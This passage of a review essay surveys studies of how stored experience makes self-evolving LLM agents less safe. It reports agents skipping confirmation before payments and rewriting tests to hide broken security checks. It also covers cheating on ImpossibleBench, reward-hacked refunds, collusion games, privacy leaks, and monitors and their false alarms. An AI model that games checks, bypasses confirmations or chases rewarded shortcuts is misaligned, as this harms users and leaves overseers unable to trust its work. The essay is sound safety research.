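*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested that possibility by filling agents' stores with experience from harmless tasks only, then giving the agents harmful tasks. With Agent Workflow Memory, harmful compliance rose in all 21 combinations of seven models and three benchmarks, by 2 to 14 points. The paper also compared ReasoningBank, on five of the models, with a prompt of the same length that had extra general instructions instead of experience. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks carried out on BrowserART, which tests web agents, and SafeAgentBench,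 which tests agents in simulated homes.

| Model | BrowserART: no memory | With experience | With other text | SafeAgentBench: no memory | With experience | With other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 | 22.0 | 17.0 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 | 64.0 | 49.0 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
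| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 79.0 | 68.0 | 15.6 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

Some of the smaller differences could be noise, but agents did worse with experience than with other text in all ten comparisons, so length can't be the main cause. In the household tests, compliance rose within the first few dozen tasks, and no model returned to its original level. Retrieving more entries at once also made agents less safe, even though each entry was harmless by itself.

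Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and concluded that the entries mostly taught agents how to carry out a task, not when to refrain. In 18 to 39 percent of the household cases, depending on the model, the stored examples had mainly fixed formatting errors that used to stop the agent from finishing. Memory had made these agents more capable, but probably no more willing to do the task.

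These tests measure how readily an agent helps someone who asks for harm. They provide little evidence that it would cause harm on its own initiative.

### Permissions that outgrow their purpose

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this, because the users in its experiments never asked for anything harmful. When an agent asked for confirmation during a minor coding chore, such as deleting an outdated file, the user replied that it didn't need to keep asking, and the agent wrote itself a note. In a new session, the agent received a high-stakes request, such as a large payment, where checking first would have revealed a problem.

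Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check less than 1 percent of the time. With the notes in memory, Sonnet skipped the check in 66 to 81 percent of episodes and Opus in 35 to 58 percent, depending on the type of task. Both models also skipped checks that they could have run without bothering the user and that the user had never objected to.

The user's reply encouraged the agent to stop asking, but only about chores where this was harmless. A single session produced the effect. The percentages probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the later scenarios to expose the problem and the harness always put the note in the prompt. A system that retrieves notes by similarity might not select a note about deleting files when the task is a payment.

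A second experiment involved habits rather than permissions. Over ten sessions, agents correctly updated outdated tests for code that worked. They then worked on code in which a security check or other safeguard was broken and the test had rightly caught it. With its own notes, Claude Sonnet 5 altered the test to hide the defect in 82 percent of episodes, compared with 3 percent without memory. In one case, agents rewrote a test so that it passed when the code gave an unknown user the right to delete data.

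Raw transcripts of the same ten sessions had almost no effect on Sonnet 5, which hid the defect only 1 percent of the time. In the payment-style tasks, transcripts were usually less harmful than notes but still raised unsafe actions well above the baseline. This fits the performance evidence, in which written lessons often lost the conditions under which they applied. For example, "Update this outdated test" had become "when a test fails, update the test".

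The result closest to null was Claude Fable 5's on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. After the ten sessions, notes raised the cheating rate of Fable 5, the strongest model tested, only from 18 to 19 percent, but raised Claude Opus 4.8's from 29 to 74 percent. But with notes from sessions in which users had described being hurt by uncritical feedback, Fable 5 claimed to find flaws in 54 percent of sound arguments, compared with at most 4 percent without memory.

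### Feedback that rewards the wrong thing

In other experiments, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which a shortcut had earned good ratings. With these histories in memory, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60 percent of cases. Without memory, no model did so in any case. This shows that a misleading history can change an agent's choices, but the experiments didn't measure how often real histories would be this misleading.

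In another test, a customer-service agent built up its own history over 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. Each check used only ten test requests, but the example suggests that a single shortcut that happens to be rewarded can affect an agent's behaviour more than dozens of ordinary episodes.

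*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such changes reinforce themselves, because an agent that gets a better reward by breaking a rule reads about it in its history and breaks the rule more often. In the paper's main test, small models lost 0.2 points for solving a maths problem directly and 0.7 for using a coding tool. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. After five rounds of easy problems, a version of Qwen3-4B trained to use the tool did so on 17 percent of hard problems, down from 57 percent, and its accuracy fell from 59 to 45 percent.

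The rewards favoured skipping the tool on easy problems, but not necessarily on hard ones. Using the tool deducted an extra 0.5 points, so it was worthwhile on a hard problem if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. The agent seems to have kept a sensible habit in a setting where it no longer improved the reward. This is a failure of learning, but calling it a loss of alignment overstates it.

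In the paper's second test, eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude, and colluders gained only if enough others joined in. When two or four colluders were enough, collusion grew over three rounds, even among agents trained to avoid it. When six or eight were needed, early attempts failed and collusion often fell to almost nothing. Experience therefore led the agents to collude more or less depending on whether collusion was rewarded. In a third test, on bargaining, models trained to stick to their assigned roles still did so over six rounds, while the same model without that training drifted from its role. All three tests are short, simple games with mostly small models, so they are more useful for illustrating a possible mechanism than for predicting what deployed agents will do.

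*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) made the conditions harsher still by planting misleading memories and having a simulated user praise risky answers. Most of the harm came from the planted memories. Qwen3-235B gave unsafe answers to 77 percent of questions in the first round, with or without the praise. By the third round, the rate was still 77 percent without the praise and 83 percent with it. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about bad memories than about gradual change.

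### Stores that grow for months

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied much longer histories in which nobody rewarded or requested bad behaviour. Office assistants worked through about 4,000 simulated messages for a medical practice or a university registrar. After every 200 messages, the researchers froze the assistant's memory store and gave it the same 40 requests. They attributed a violation to memory only if the assistant behaved safely without the store and the unsafe content matched something in the store, such as another patient's details.

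With several memory designs, the violation rate rose to between 30 and 50 percent as the memory store grew. It stayed flat, mostly between 10 and 20 percent, when the assistant could see only recent messages. The researchers had picked requests that caused trouble in a pilot, so these rates are far higher than a real office should expect. Selecting them this way doesn't explain the rise, because the requests never changed and randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates.

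Without this control, a study could easily attribute violations to memory when they have another cause. In the same paper, violations accumulated for assistants both with and without memory on 1,867 real emails from the energy company Enron. The emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse, so both assistants had more opportunities to reveal something they shouldn't.

An agent with memory can still give unsafe advice if it fails to use what it has stored. *PerMemSafe* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice when advice that is safe for most people would harm a particular user, based on what that user revealed over long conversations. For example, an agent might suggest a grapefruit diet to someone who mentioned weeks earlier that they take a medicine that reacts with grapefruit. Even the best agent was safe only about half the time. This isn't evidence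 that memory makes agents less safe, since an agent without memory couldn't catch the problem at all. The paper's own memory system, which looks for such risks as it stores information, improved safety by 23.8 percent over earlier systems.

Harmless memories about a user can also lead a model to treat that user's harmful requests as justified, as Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*.

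### Why conduct can change without a gain in success

Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank barely changed success on WebArena when Ye and colleagues reran them, but both made agents more willing to carry out harmful tasks in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The models were different, but the results are compatible. Most performance benchmarks contain only tasks that the agent should complete, so they don't measure whether it has become worse at recognising tasks it should refuse, question or check first.

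Suppose an agent handles 1,000 jobs, and in 10 of them it should check with the user before acting. It then writes itself a note never to ask. If it does the other 990 jobs as before, a benchmark made up of only those 990 will show a memory gain of zero, even though the agent now gets all 10 risky jobs wrong.

Liang and colleagues describe this in terms of scope. A careful note records both an action and the context in which it is appropriate, while a careless one records only the action:

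careful note = (act, in context c₀)

careless note = (act, in any context)

If acting directly is safe only in c₀, an agent that follows the careful note exactly never causes harm. An agent that follows the careless note causes harm in a share of situations equal to P(context ≠ c₀), which is 1 percent of all jobs in the example. The careless note does no harm in c₀, so testing in that context won't reveal the difference between the two notes.

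The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) states that evidence about capability is not evidence about safety. This weakens the argument that small gains mean small risks. Small gains are some reason to expect few new abilities, but little reason to expect that an agent will use its existing abilities safely.

### Whether people can catch the problem by reading

The second view depends on someone finding the bad notes, which is hard. Liang and colleagues had 599 permission notes rated for scope, and 93 percent were broader than what the user had said. But the broader notes did not consistently lead to more unsafe actions, so a reviewer who judged notes only by their wording would often misjudge which were dangerous. Most bad notes also look innocent, so a filter that searches for malicious content would miss them.

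Checking what the harness has retrieved for the task at hand may work better. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the request with the retrieved entries before the agent responds. It caught 97 to 98 percent of violations, but its reported accuracy scores imply that roughly half of its warnings in the medical practice and about 60 percent at the registrar were false alarms. The share would be higher in normal use, where violations are rarer than in a test of troublesome requests. This many false alarms might still be acceptable if a warning only meant that the agent answered without memory.

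Simple instructions help somewhat. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references and not as rules, it refused 66.9 percent of harmful requests instead of 54.4 percent, still far below the original 99.4 percent. Zhao and colleagues found that storing examples of refusals made agents safer but also made them refuse more harmless tasks. *TAME* (2026) reports a better trade-off with a system that evaluates memories for trustworthiness as well as usefulness. The system lost less safety and still performed well on tasks.

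Letting the agent correct its own memories had mixed results. In *MemEvoBench*, a memory-correction tool cut Qwen3-235B's unsafe answers in the first round from 77 to 20 percent. On tasks that required the model to use software, they fell only from 77 to 70 percent. Such a tool also breaks DeChant's rule that agents should not edit their own memories. An agent can use it to remove accurate records that reflect badly on it.

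Deleting the whole store remains the most reliable remedy, but it can't undo a payment the agent has already made or remove notes that other copies have saved elsewhere. It also deletes everything useful the agent has learned, so operators may be reluctant to do it until something has visibly gone wrong.
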